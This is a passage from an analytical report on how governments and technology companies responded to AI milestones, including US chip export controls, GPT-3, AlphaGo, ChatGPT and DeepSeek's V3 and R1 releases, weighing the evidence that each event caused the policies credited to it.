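The Bureau explained its reasons at length in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve military decisions and autonomous weapons, to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to watch its own citizens. It also noted China's stated goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which came from the 2017 national plan. In explaining its reasons, the Bureau did not mention GPT-3 or any other language model. It said in its press release, *Commerce Implements New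 Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that the rules built on earlier policies.

Those policies were old. The new rules tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that the Bureau had blacklisted between 2015 and 2021. It had listed four of them in February 2015, more than five years before GPT-3, because it believed their supercomputers were helping to develop nuclear explosives. In an August 2022 rule, it explained that a new transistor design makes chips faster and resistant to radiation, which helps defence satellites as well as commercial products. In October it said that faster chips also help to model nuclear explosions and missiles, and gave this as a reason for restricting the help Americans could give Chinese chip factories.

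Officials may have had language models in mind without saying so. The controls restricted the kind of chip on which developers trained them. Nvidia's V100 and A100 were the most popular processors among the Chinese developers whom Ding and Xiao studied, and the A100 was fast enough to need a licence under the new rules. Anyone in Washington who believed the scaling hypothesis would have seen restricting chips as the best way to slow a rival. The Bureau also wrote that it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for purposes contrary to American interests, which is broad enough to cover language models. But officials gave the weapons and the supercomputers as their reasons, and those are enough to explain the rules.

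On the evidence available, the controls do not count as a response to an AI milestone. But they show that a government can act urgently on AI computing without a public demonstration to alarm it. The Bureau brought in the controls on manufacturing equipment the same day, without the usual period for comment, and cited an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. American officials had understood for decades what nuclear simulation was worth to a rival. Most of the cost fell on companies that could no longer sell to China, and little on the Treasury, so C was low for the people making the decision.

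In late 2022, many people expected the controls to severely harm Chinese AI. Singer and Sheehan judge that the effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

### Why governments did so little about language models

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in the first months of the pandemic, when ministers had more pressing concerns. That may explain why governments did not respond in the summer of 2020, but it is a poor explanation for the following two years. Governments paid attention to technology, including AI, throughout the pandemic. Beijing disciplined an entire industry, and the American commission produced 66 recommendations in a single quarter.

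Limited access to GPT-3 probably mattered more. OpenAI had opened its online service only to selected outsiders, so most officials had to rely on a technical paper or a newspaper article. But several of the American commissioners could easily have arranged a demonstration, and very likely at least one of them saw one. OpenAI did not offer the service in China at all, and this restriction alarmed at least one expert at BAAI more than easy access might have.

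The lack of an obvious military use is a better-supported explanation. A short September briefing, *GPT-3 AI language tool calls for cautious optimism* (2020), covered possible business applications, bias and misuse, and treated government as another customer that might buy flawed AI tools. When the Bureau of Industry and Security explained two years later why computing mattered to national security, it wrote about missiles, radar and nuclear tests, none of which GPT-3 could help with.

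GPT-3 might have been useful to intelligence agencies. The commissioners wrote in their draft that perhaps no national security function was better suited to AI than intelligence work, where machines would translate foreign languages and sift huge quantities of text. A better GPT-3 was an obvious candidate for this work, but GPT-3 itself made things up, and analysts can't use a program that invents part of what a document says. Officials would therefore have had to see value in a successor that nobody had built.

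What governments did was inconspicuous partly because they already had plans under way. China had BAAI and Peng Cheng Lab, France had a public supercomputer, and the United States had a commission and soon a task force. Each could take account of GPT-3 without a minister's decision. A model of that size was also cheap enough to fit into an existing research budget, as it was for DeepMind. Cottier noticed that states preferred to sponsor capable organisations rather than set up their own teams, and a sponsor's contribution is easy to overlook.

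"Little state urgency" therefore fairly describes how national leaders reacted to GPT-3, but not how they treated AI generally, since the American chip controls were clearly urgent. It also understates the urgency among some people below the national leadership. BAAI had a first, small language model ready within six months, and one of its experts was already talking about an arms race. Cottier thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had secretly built models like GPT-3, though he knew of none. If any had, their leaders did not disclose it, although several private companies announced such models.

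## AlphaGo and ChatGPT: two milestones that did provoke rivals

In March 2016 a program called AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and two days after the last game South Korea's president announced a fund for AI research. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and before Christmas Google was moving teams onto products to compete with it. No president or prime minister is known to have reacted like this to AlexNet, GPT-2 or GPT-3. AlphaGo and ChatGPT are therefore useful for comparison, provided that they caused the responses credited to them. The causal link is most disputed for the most famous response, China's national AI plan of July 2017.

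### The matches in Seoul and Wuzhen

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround each other's stones. There are more possible positions than atoms in the known universe, so a computer cannot win by working through them all. DeepMind used neural networks to narrow the search. Kania (2017) explains in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that AlphaGo's "policy networks" selected moves and its "value networks" evaluated positions. The program learned first from human experts' games and then from games against itself. In 2014, according to Quartz, people still expected machines to need another decade to reach AlphaGo's level.

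AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 it played Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player and the world's number one, at Wuzhen in eastern China, and won all three games. The investor Kai-Fu Lee writes in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million people in China, about a fifth of the population, watched the Seoul match, while most Americans barely noticed it. Go probably began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and scholars there once had to master it as one of four arts.

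Officials in China and South Korea took AlphaGo's victories as evidence about AI as a whole, even though AlphaGo could only play Go and the matches did not prove that the same method could fly a drone or run a factory. GPT-3 could do many unrelated tasks, but most officials saw it as only a text generator.

Chinese authorities banned live broadcasts of the Ke Jie match. Axios's *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017) treats the ban as an attempt to hide a champion's humiliation, which would mean the defeat troubled officials. But official media covered the event extensively, as Kania points out, so the result was not hidden. She suggests the sensitive subject may have been Google, which had left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and espionage.

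### Two professors and an investor

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The aim was for China to match the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The claim that AlphaGo caused the plan rests mainly on one newspaper report. The *New York Times* spoke to two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. Both said that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians, according to the text reprinted in Gotcha Mobi's *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*. They described it as a sort of Sputnik moment that opened the way for new funding.

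Many later accounts repeat this testimony, with varying force. Quartz wrote that the defeats had "played a role", and Axios that they had led China to a Sputnik moment. Ding, too, relied on the *Times* when he wrote that officials had immediately reconsidered their strategy. These accounts therefore amount to one piece of evidence, from two people. The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017) adds that the pair had helped shape the plan. They were well placed to know what officials were saying, but they also had a reason to present their own work as the product of a national awakening.

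Kai-Fu Lee gives a more personal account, from an office in the Beijing district where many of China's AI companies are based. He writes that the country fell into an "artificial intelligence fever" overnight, though he concedes that the excitement did not quite match America's reaction to Sputnik. He mostly describes investors, students and company founders, whom he knew well, and says less about ministers. He reports that Chinese investors supplied 48% of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2017, ahead of the United States for the first time, and treats this as a response to the government's plan. But the plan came out in the second half of that year, so investors must have committed much of the money before then.

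He also notes that the State Council issued the plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last game. Ke Jie's defeat almost certainly did not cause the plan, though the timing makes it look that way.

### What China was already planning

Chinese ministries had been writing AI into their plans since at least 2015. Ding argues that the 2017 plan formalised existing work and signalled its importance, and he lists many of the earlier documents. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) has a similar list. A Wilson Center (2017) brief, published a month before the plan, already counted two central government plans focused on AI. Another date comes from Fudan University's notice about a professor's new committee post, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016).

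| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | "Internet Plus" plan includes support for AI companies |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three ministries issue a five-year robotics plan |
| May 2016 | Ministries issue a three-year AI plan under "Internet Plus" |
| July 2016 | Government lists 15 science "megaprojects", none of them for AI |
| By September 2016 | Science ministry orders a strategy for leading in AI by 2030 |
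| October 2016 | White House publishes its first report on AI |
| February 2017 | "AI 2.0" becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | State Council publishes the national plan |

The science ministry had asked the Chinese Academy of Engineering for a strategy with the 2030 goal at least eight months before Ke Jie played AlphaGo. His defeat may have affected how the government presented the plan, but it came too late to have prompted it.

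Lee Sedol's defeat came early enough to influence the strategy ordered by September 2016. That strategy aimed at leadership, whereas the ministries' plan of May had aimed at a large market and some world-class companies. Officials had probably drafted most of the May plan before the match, so this rise in ambition is what one would expect if AlphaGo had impressed them. It is the best evidence in the planning record for the professors' claim. The list of megaprojects is evidence against the claim, or at least suggests that officials were slow to act if they reconsidered immediately. Four months after the Seoul match, the government named 15 technologies for special funding and left AI out, then added it seven months later.

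The plan's technical content owed little to AlphaGo. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) had already set out a research agenda built on big data, crowd intelligence, the combination of different media, joint human and machine intelligence, and autonomous systems. All five reappear in the national plan, and Pan Yunhe later chaired the committee that advised on carrying it out. Pan justified his agenda by citing China's social needs and changes in the information available to computers.

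Other parts of the Chinese plan may have come from Washington. The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016, and a *New York Times* article that CNAS (2018) republished called the plan "remarkably similar" to them. Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) bases its argument on this resemblance. Ding agrees that Chinese planners watched American policy closely, but warns that American analysts may be too quick to see it reflected in China's. The reports cannot explain the 2030 goal, which the science ministry had set before the first of them appeared. Their influence is also compatible with AlphaGo's, since the Go match could have motivated the plan while the reports shaped its structure.

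Officials had domestic reasons too. Ding calls economic benefit the main immediate force behind China's AI policy. The ministries were also competing with one another. The May 2016 plan had given four agencies a share of AI policy, but the State Council's plan put the implementation office under the science ministry alone and did not mention the other three. One researcher Ding cites thought the science ministry was staking its claim to high technology. Rogier Creemers titled his section of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written with Triolo and colleagues, "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning".

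State spending on the plan is harder to trace than the official documents. The plan's main figures are targets for the AI industry's gross output, which was to grow from about 15 billion yuan in 2017 to 150 billion in 2020 and 1 trillion in 2030, and they don't show how much the state would spend. Megaproject status usually brings substantial funding, but critics of earlier megaprojects said that ministries had repackaged existing programmes. Tianjin, a city near Beijing, announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan. Triolo and Goodrich judged in early 2018 that the government was "riding a wave" of private investment, and wondered whether the plan would fade away as earlier national pushes on big data and the "internet of things" had.

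According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, worry about Western AI, as demonstrated by AlphaGo, catalysed Chinese state support "to some extent". The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. China would very likely have produced a national AI plan without AlphaGo, though perhaps a year or two later and from a ministry instead of the cabinet. The education act that followed Sputnik had a similar history.

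### AlphaGo in Chinese military writing

The evidence from the Chinese armed forces is better because their officers wrote about AlphaGo at the time. In April 2016, a month after the Seoul match, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission attended a workshop on AlphaGo's implications for military command. Kania, writing six weeks before the national plan appeared, found that AlphaGo had captured the military's imagination "at the highest levels". She noted that the People's Liberation Army, which usually learns from other countries' wars, was learning from a game this time.

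The officers reasoned that a program able to beat the best human at Go might one day help a commander choose between plans, though the matches had not demonstrated this. Some expected battles to speed up until people could no longer keep pace with the machines and human control became a liability. In the earlier arithmetic, AlphaGo raised V for the officers more than AlexNet had, because Go, unlike labelling photographs, resembles a commander's work.

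In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), a doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to test whether AlphaGo had a real effect. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which combines other data series into a comparison that closely follows the series of interest before an event. If the two then separate, the gap is an estimate of the event's effect. Xiao found a significant increase in military publications on AI after AlphaGo.

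The method partly answers the objection that interest in AI was rising anyway. That objection has some force, since the Pentagon had announced a strategy in 2014 that relied heavily on new technology, and the Chinese military had responded by planning more investment in AI. But the method cannot separate AlphaGo's effect from that of anything else that drew attention to AI in the same months, such as the American reports. Xiao's result also shows only that AlphaGo changed what officers wrote about. This is weaker than showing that it changed what the armed forces bought, because articles cost much less than weapons.

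Xiao, quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), also reports that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's capabilities to American state power. They treated a game-playing program, built by a British company with an American owner, as evidence of what the American government could do. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations makes the stronger claim that AlphaGo taught China how important AI would be and that China was behind. The military writing supports that claim better than the civilian plans do.

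### South Korea's fund

President Park Geun-hye announced on 17 March 2016 that South Korea would spend 1 trillion won on AI over five years. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* puts this at about $860 million and quotes her as saying that, thanks to the "AlphaGo shock", "we have learned the importance of AI before it ...". She spoke at a meeting with AI experts that HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* calls "hastily-arranged", and also promised a council of about 20 officials and civilian experts to reform public research.

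This is much clearer evidence than anything from Beijing, because a head of government publicly gave AlphaGo as her reason within two days of the last game. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* also describes the public mood, citing a Korean headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent's remark that many people had spent the evening drinking.

Two days is too short to design a five-year research budget. According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, the government would support a research centre that several private companies were setting up near Seoul, and would fund its core projects once it was established. The companies and the science ministry had presumably been talking for some time. AlphaGo is unlikely to have produced the whole scheme, but it very probably determined the timing and prominence of Park's announcement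 and may have increased the sum.

South Korea's fund came to about $170 million a year for five years and depended partly on private companies. That is a serious research programme for a country of its size, but hardly a crash programme. Analysts later told the *South China Morning Post* that South Korea was far behind and would struggle to keep up with China and the United States.

South Korea's reaction to AlphaGo shows that a government can respond to an AI milestone without fearing an enemy. AlphaGo belonged to a company from a friendly country and posed no military threat, yet South Korea's president acted within days. Public embarrassment over something a country cares about can be enough, at least for a response of this size. This case helps narrow down why governments stayed calm after AlexNet in 2012, which may have been because no hostile state was involved or because the first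 uses were commercial.

### What was new in ChatGPT

OpenAI had already sold most of the technology in ChatGPT. ChatGPT was most similar to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training, which OpenAI had made the default in its paid service in January 2022. To build InstructGPT, OpenAI had people write good answers to sample requests and then rank several answers from the model. It trained a second network to predict those rankings, and adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. InstructGPT usually answered a question, whereas GPT-3 might respond by adding more questions, as if continuing a list.

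OpenAI trained ChatGPT much as it had trained InstructGPT, but used conversations and started from a newer model whose main training had ended in early 2022. A programmer could have built something similar on OpenAI's existing service months earlier. In notes later added to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern calls ChatGPT a "somewhat improved InstructGPT" with a more convenient web interface.

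ChatGPT's interface mattered more than the technical changes. Anyone with a web browser could use it for free, without writing code. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a million people had signed up within five days.

A rival laboratory learned from ChatGPT's release how many people wanted such a system, but almost nothing about whether one was possible or how to make it. A research manager at Google who had been guessing at V, the value of owning such a model, could now cite a million users, and soon many more.

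### Google's code red

Google was still hesitating two weeks later. In mid-December, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, by then head of Google's AI research, had told employees that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because its reputation would suffer if a chatbot gave wrong answers. On 21 December, the *New York Times* reported that management had declared a "code red". Citing a memo and a recording, it said that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had disrupted the work of many groups to deal with the threat from ChatGPT, and that teams were moving to new AI products.

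The later steps came quickly:

- On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard, a day before Microsoft introduced a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology inside.
- On 21 March it opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain.
- On 20 April Pichai announced that Google Brain and DeepMind would merge.

ChatGPT led Google to release technology it already had. Bard, which came out less than four months after ChatGPT, ran on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had first shown in May 2021 but had kept from the public. Google could move so fast because it had already done the longest part of the work.

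The merger was a bigger step, because Google had kept its two laboratories apart for nine years. Pichai said that a single team backed by Google's computing power would make faster progress, but that would have been just as true in 2021, before ChatGPT. Gwern attributes the merger to ChatGPT. He says the merger also ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption pictures and control a robot arm, because DeepMind now had to concentrate on Gemini, its competitor to ChatGPT. Gwern is an outsider, and companies rarely reorganise for just one reason, but the timing fits. If he is right about Gato, Google gave up research it had valued in order to catch up, which is closer to a crash programme than anything a large company is known to have done after AlexNet or GPT-3.

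ChatGPT threatened Google's business because it answered questions that people would otherwise have typed into Google's search engine, which earned most of the company's money. Microsoft, already a competitor in search, added to the threat when it began putting the technology into Bing.

### Gwern's wrong prediction

In 2022 Gwern predicted that large companies would be "too terrified of PR" to let the public use their best models directly. He expected them to use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, while start-ups produced the striking applications. He later called this his "most important wrong prediction", because ChatGPT had panicked the large companies into removing their guardrails.

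Gwern was right about more than he acknowledged. The striking application did come from a smaller company, and Dean's remarks to employees were very close to the caution Gwern had described. His forecast failed because he left out what a company would do once the risk of losing its customers outweighed the risk of embarrassment.

Gwern does not blame himself, because he thinks nobody can foresee a Sputnik moment. He writes that nobody inside or outside OpenAI realised how popular ChatGPT would become, partly because "ordinary people don't know what it will take to convince them". He thinks the moment might otherwise not have come until OpenAI released GPT-4, its next large model, or until people encountered the personality of Claude 3, a later model from Anthropic.

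This is persuasive about the date and the product, but less so about the kind of event. Interest in GPT-3 jumped once outsiders could try it, which was some reason to expect a larger reaction if everybody could try a better version. A careful observer could have said that public access would probably matter without knowing which release would set off a rush. The attention AlphaGo drew was even more predictable. Anyone who knew how much Go meant in Seoul and Beijing could have guessed that a defeat there would make news, whatever governments then did about it.

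### The rush in China

Chinese companies reacted almost as fast as Google, although ChatGPT was not officially available in China. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT* that by mid-February 2023, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had all announced alternatives, and the share prices of Chinese AI companies had soared. Baidu said it had nearly finished testing a chatbot called Ernie and would release it in March.

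Some of these announcements deserve caution, because a company has an incentive to mention a chatbot if doing so raises its share price, regardless of its actual technical work. Baidu's claim was solid because it had been building its Ernie language models since 2019. Like Google, it was turning existing research into a product. Baidu presented its chatbot on 16 March and opened it to the public at the end of August.

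Matsakis lists several reasons why Chinese companies might be slow to follow. They had to censor political content, which is difficult because a chatbot's answers are hard to predict. Graham Webster of Stanford University wondered how soon somebody would get a forbidden answer out of Ernie. New rules required companies to label generated text and images, the American chip controls of October 2022 threatened their supply of processors, and many of China's best researchers worked abroad. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment still expected a Chinese equivalent relatively soon, though perhaps not quite as good. A Microsoft executive told journalists that China was months rather than years behind, and ranked BAAI, the state-backed academy in Beijing, among the world's three leaders.

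These obstacles affected how the companies released their chatbots but did little to deter them. After GPT-3, Baidu, Inspur and Huawei had announced large models over a period of months, mainly to other researchers. In early 2023 the same industry was competing for ordinary users and investors while still recovering from Beijing's long campaign against technology companies.

### What governments did in 2023

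On 13 February 2023, Beijing's municipal government promised to support companies that built competitors to ChatGPT. This is the earliest clear case of a government responding to ChatGPT by trying to match it. National governments took longer, and much of what they did was meant to control the technology.

| Government | Measures to compete | Measures to regulate or reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| China | Beijing's promise of support, February | Rules on generative AI: draft in April, in force in August |
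| Britain | £900 million for computing, March; £100 million for a taskforce on large models, April | International AI Safety Summit and a safety institute, November |
| European Union | Access to public supercomputers for start-ups, September | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, agreed in December |
| United States | $140 million for research institutes, May | Voluntary promises from seven companies, July; executive order, October |

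China's rules are the easiest to connect with ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration's deepfake rules, which already covered generated text, took effect in January, yet the agency published a new draft on nearly the same subject only three months later, so something must have changed in between. The draft required companies to ensure that generated content was true and accurate, a standard no chatbot could meet. The final version called for effective steps to improve accuracy instead, and it exempted products not offered to the public. Officials were trying to control chatbots without putting their makers out of business. The softer final rules fit Singer and Sheehan's view that Beijing was now trying to catch up.

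Britain spent the most on competing, but ChatGPT was only part of the reason. The £900 million, mostly for a very powerful supercomputer, followed an official review of the country's computing needs that had begun in 2022. The taskforce was a more direct response to ChatGPT. Ministers created this small programme specifically for the kind of large model behind ChatGPT, and at first they talked about giving Britain capabilities of its own. Within months its main work had become testing other developers' models for danger, and in November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

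The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, long before ChatGPT. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, member states approved a version with a new passage on general-purpose AI, too soon for ChatGPT to have been the reason. The European Parliament added duties for the makers of large models in June 2023, and the final compromise reserved the strictest duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, about 30 times as many as were used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT probably made these provisions much more prominent in a law the EU was going to pass anyway.

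American policy moved faster than it had after GPT-3. The White House called in the heads of the leading AI companies on 4 May and obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies in July. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order also called for a pilot version of the national research resource that a task force had spent two years planning. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls that October too, but that policy predated ChatGPT.

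None of these governments is known to have begun a crash programme to build a better chatbot. The $140 million that Washington announced in May was tiny beside Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. American companies were already racing, so the government had little reason to fund its own effort. It focused instead on the risks that the companies might neglect.

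### A lost game and a free product

People without technical training could see for themselves that Lee Sedol had lost to AlphaGo and that ChatGPT had written a decent letter. AlexNet and GPT-3 had reached their first audiences as tables of results. With AlphaGo and ChatGPT, ministers and chief executives could form an opinion without waiting for an adviser, and they knew that voters, customers and shareholders were forming opinions too.

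Each milestone also had an identifiable loser. AlphaGo beat South Korean and Chinese champions at a game both countries took seriously, and ChatGPT was praised as a replacement for Google Search. By contrast, researchers could read the GPT-3 paper without concluding that their own country or employer had been defeated.

A public defeat does not always provoke a rival government to invest. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the Russian world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, a game with great prestige in Russia, but no large Russian AI programme is known to have followed. Russia was short of money at the time. Deep Blue was also a less promising model than AlphaGo because, as Kai-Fu Lee explains, it relied on special hardware, brute-force calculation and advice from chess champions, none of which would work on much besides chess. AlphaGo ran on deep learning, which companies were already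 using to recognise faces and speech, so when the Chinese and Korean governments wanted to spend money on AI, they could fund a technology that already had other uses.

The two milestones provoked different rivals because they threatened different things. AlphaGo took no customers from anyone, but it hurt national standing and, in the eyes of Chinese officers, the military balance, so the clearest responses came from a president and an army. ChatGPT threatened revenue, and companies reacted within weeks, while governments took months and often responded with regulation.

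The pressure from a Go match also depended on other people continuing to draw attention to it. The Seoul match lasted a week, and viewers could not try AlphaGo themselves to find out what else it might do. It influenced China's plans through professors, officers and planners who had their own purposes, which is largely why its contribution to the 2017 plan is so hard to measure. ChatGPT stayed online, so Google's executives and customers could use it every day.

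## DeepSeek's models: a month between the evidence and the alarm

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, affiliated with a hedge fund. On 27 December 2024 it published a report on V3, a language model that it called comparable to the best American ones and said it had trained with $5.6 million worth of computing. American technology shares fell sharply a month later, on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3. The two releases are easier to compare than AlexNet and AlphaGo because they came from the same country and company and shared most of their technology.

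### What DeepSeek published, and when

DeepSeek was already advertising low cost in May 2024, when it put "economical" in the title of its V2 paper (listed in the references of *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). V2 used two money-saving techniques that DeepSeek kept for V3. One sends each token to only a few groups of units, called experts, instead of using the whole network as a dense model like GPT-3 does. The other reduces running costs by compressing the data the model stores about text it has already processed.

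V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China because of the American export controls. DeepSeek set out the cost in a table on the report's fifth page:

| Stage of training | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
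|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training on answering and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. That is ten times as many as GPT-3 took, for less than half the cost Cottier estimated for GPT-3's final training run.

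The $5.6 million excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek wrote below the table, earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek calculated the figure as if it had rented its chips for $2 an hour, though it had its own cluster. It had also used a model from its unreleased R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and 5,000 chip hours probably don't cover the cost of developing that model.

Even so, the figure was low by the standards of the time. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares it with Stanford University's estimates of $79 million in computing for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. Age could help explain the gap with GPT-4, which was 21 months older than V3, since Meta's copy of GPT-3 had already shown how much cheaper a model becomes after two years. Age explains less of the gap with Llama 3.1, which Meta had released only five months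 before V3. However, DeepSeek reported its own costs, and Taboga notes that later analysts doubted them.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It works through a problem in writing before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 did. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training. DeepSeek gave an experimental version problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and had it write 16 answers to each. Training then made the better answers more likely, using a score for each one:

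score = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16

Suppose a right answer gets 1, a wrong one gets 0, and four of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Without being shown how to reason, the model improved its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. DeepSeek then added more stages to make R1's writing more readable.

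R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the preview version of o1, and let anyone download and reuse R1.

### Between 27 December and 27 January

An investor who read the V3 report over the New Year could have worked out most of what frightened the market four weeks later. In it, DeepSeek gave the chips, hours and cost of training, and claimed results close to those of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cost of training R1 was not public in January. Taboga cites an account from September 2025 that puts the computing for its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage described above, at $294,000. Many writers have since attributed to R1 the $6 million figure that DeepSeek published for V3 in December. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s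 Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* both do this.

Few people outside the field paid attention at first. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of posts on the social network from 1 January to 1 March 2025, finds relative quiet before a spike in posts about DeepSeek. The researchers date the event to 27 January instead of R1's release a week earlier because public attention peaked then. By that date DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that it also led the charts in Britain and China.

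R1 gave investors some new information. V3 was a cheap equivalent of ordinary chatbots, while R1 came close to the newest kind of American model and sold for a small fraction of the price. But if investors had been reacting only to this, they should have sold on 20 or 21 January. Taboga finds that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses had circulated.

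The app probably brought DeepSeek to the attention of people outside the field, as the free web page had done for ChatGPT. A fund manager who would never read a technical report could ask R1 a question, watch it reason, and see in the app rankings that millions of others were doing the same. The app's effect can't be separated from that of the press, since newspapers wrote about its popularity and their articles sent it more users. Investors might eventually have noticed V3's cost without R1, but they had not reacted in the four weeks after it was published.

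### The fall in technology shares

Taboga gives the change in prices from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January:

| Share or index | Change |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX index of semiconductor companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |

Nvidia lost about $590 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. American technology shares lost $1 trillion in total, according to *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, an article by Huw Roberts for RUSI, a British defence institute. Companies were also reporting earnings at the time, and Taboga warns that these are raw price changes, not estimates of DeepSeek's effect. Still, it is hard to find another reason for Nvidia to lose a sixth of its value in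 a day.

Investors sold shares in the company that makes AI chips but kept their shares in Meta and Amazon, which buy those chips in huge quantities. They seem to have feared mainly that AI would need less hardware than they had thought. After Sputnik, by contrast, Americans concluded that their country had spent too little. DeepSeek's news mostly lowered C, the cost of the attempt, and an American laboratory that believed the news could have decided to spend less.

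A fall in share prices also doesn't count as a response here, because shareholders are not DeepSeek's rivals. OpenAI was a rival, and it acted quickly. Mercer and colleagues, writing in early February, report that OpenAI had cut its prices twice in recent days. On 29 January it said that DeepSeek might have improperly "distilled" its models, meaning trained a model on their output. Two days later it released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI had already previewed it in December, so R1 could have affected only the timing and terms of the release.

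In August 2025 OpenAI released models that anyone could download. Taboga sees this as part of the American companies' response to Chinese competition, which is plausible because OpenAI had not released a language model this way since GPT-2.

American companies did not buy fewer chips. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Taboga explains this with the old observation that people often use more of something in total once it becomes cheaper to use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly traffic grew about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold.

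### What Washington did

President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day of the stock market fall, and said cheaper AI could be a good thing. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's products, and Texas banned them from state devices on 31 January. Australia removed them from federal government systems on 4 February, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction in July. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill to stop US federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries, reached the Senate in June 2025, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026.

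These were real responses, with dates and a stated cause, but they required little effort. Banning an app protects the data on government devices without helping anyone build a better model.

The large sums and programmes of that period are much harder to connect with DeepSeek:

- Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in computing for OpenAI, became public on 21 January. That was a day after R1's release and six days before the panic, and nobody arranges $500 billion overnight. The money was also to come from private companies.
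- Trump ordered a national AI action plan on 23 January, four days before the fall. His administration published it in July, so DeepSeek could have influenced what it contained, but not the decision to write it.
- In November he launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in science, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. This came ten months after the panic, and an executive order cannot provide new money by itself.

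The dates rule out alarm over DeepSeek as a cause of Stargate and leave DeepSeek as one possible influence among many on the Genesis Mission. Someone looking back at 2025 could still easily arrange these events into a story in which alarm led to mobilisation, as later writers did with China's 2017 plan and the Go match two months before it.

### Was it a Sputnik moment?

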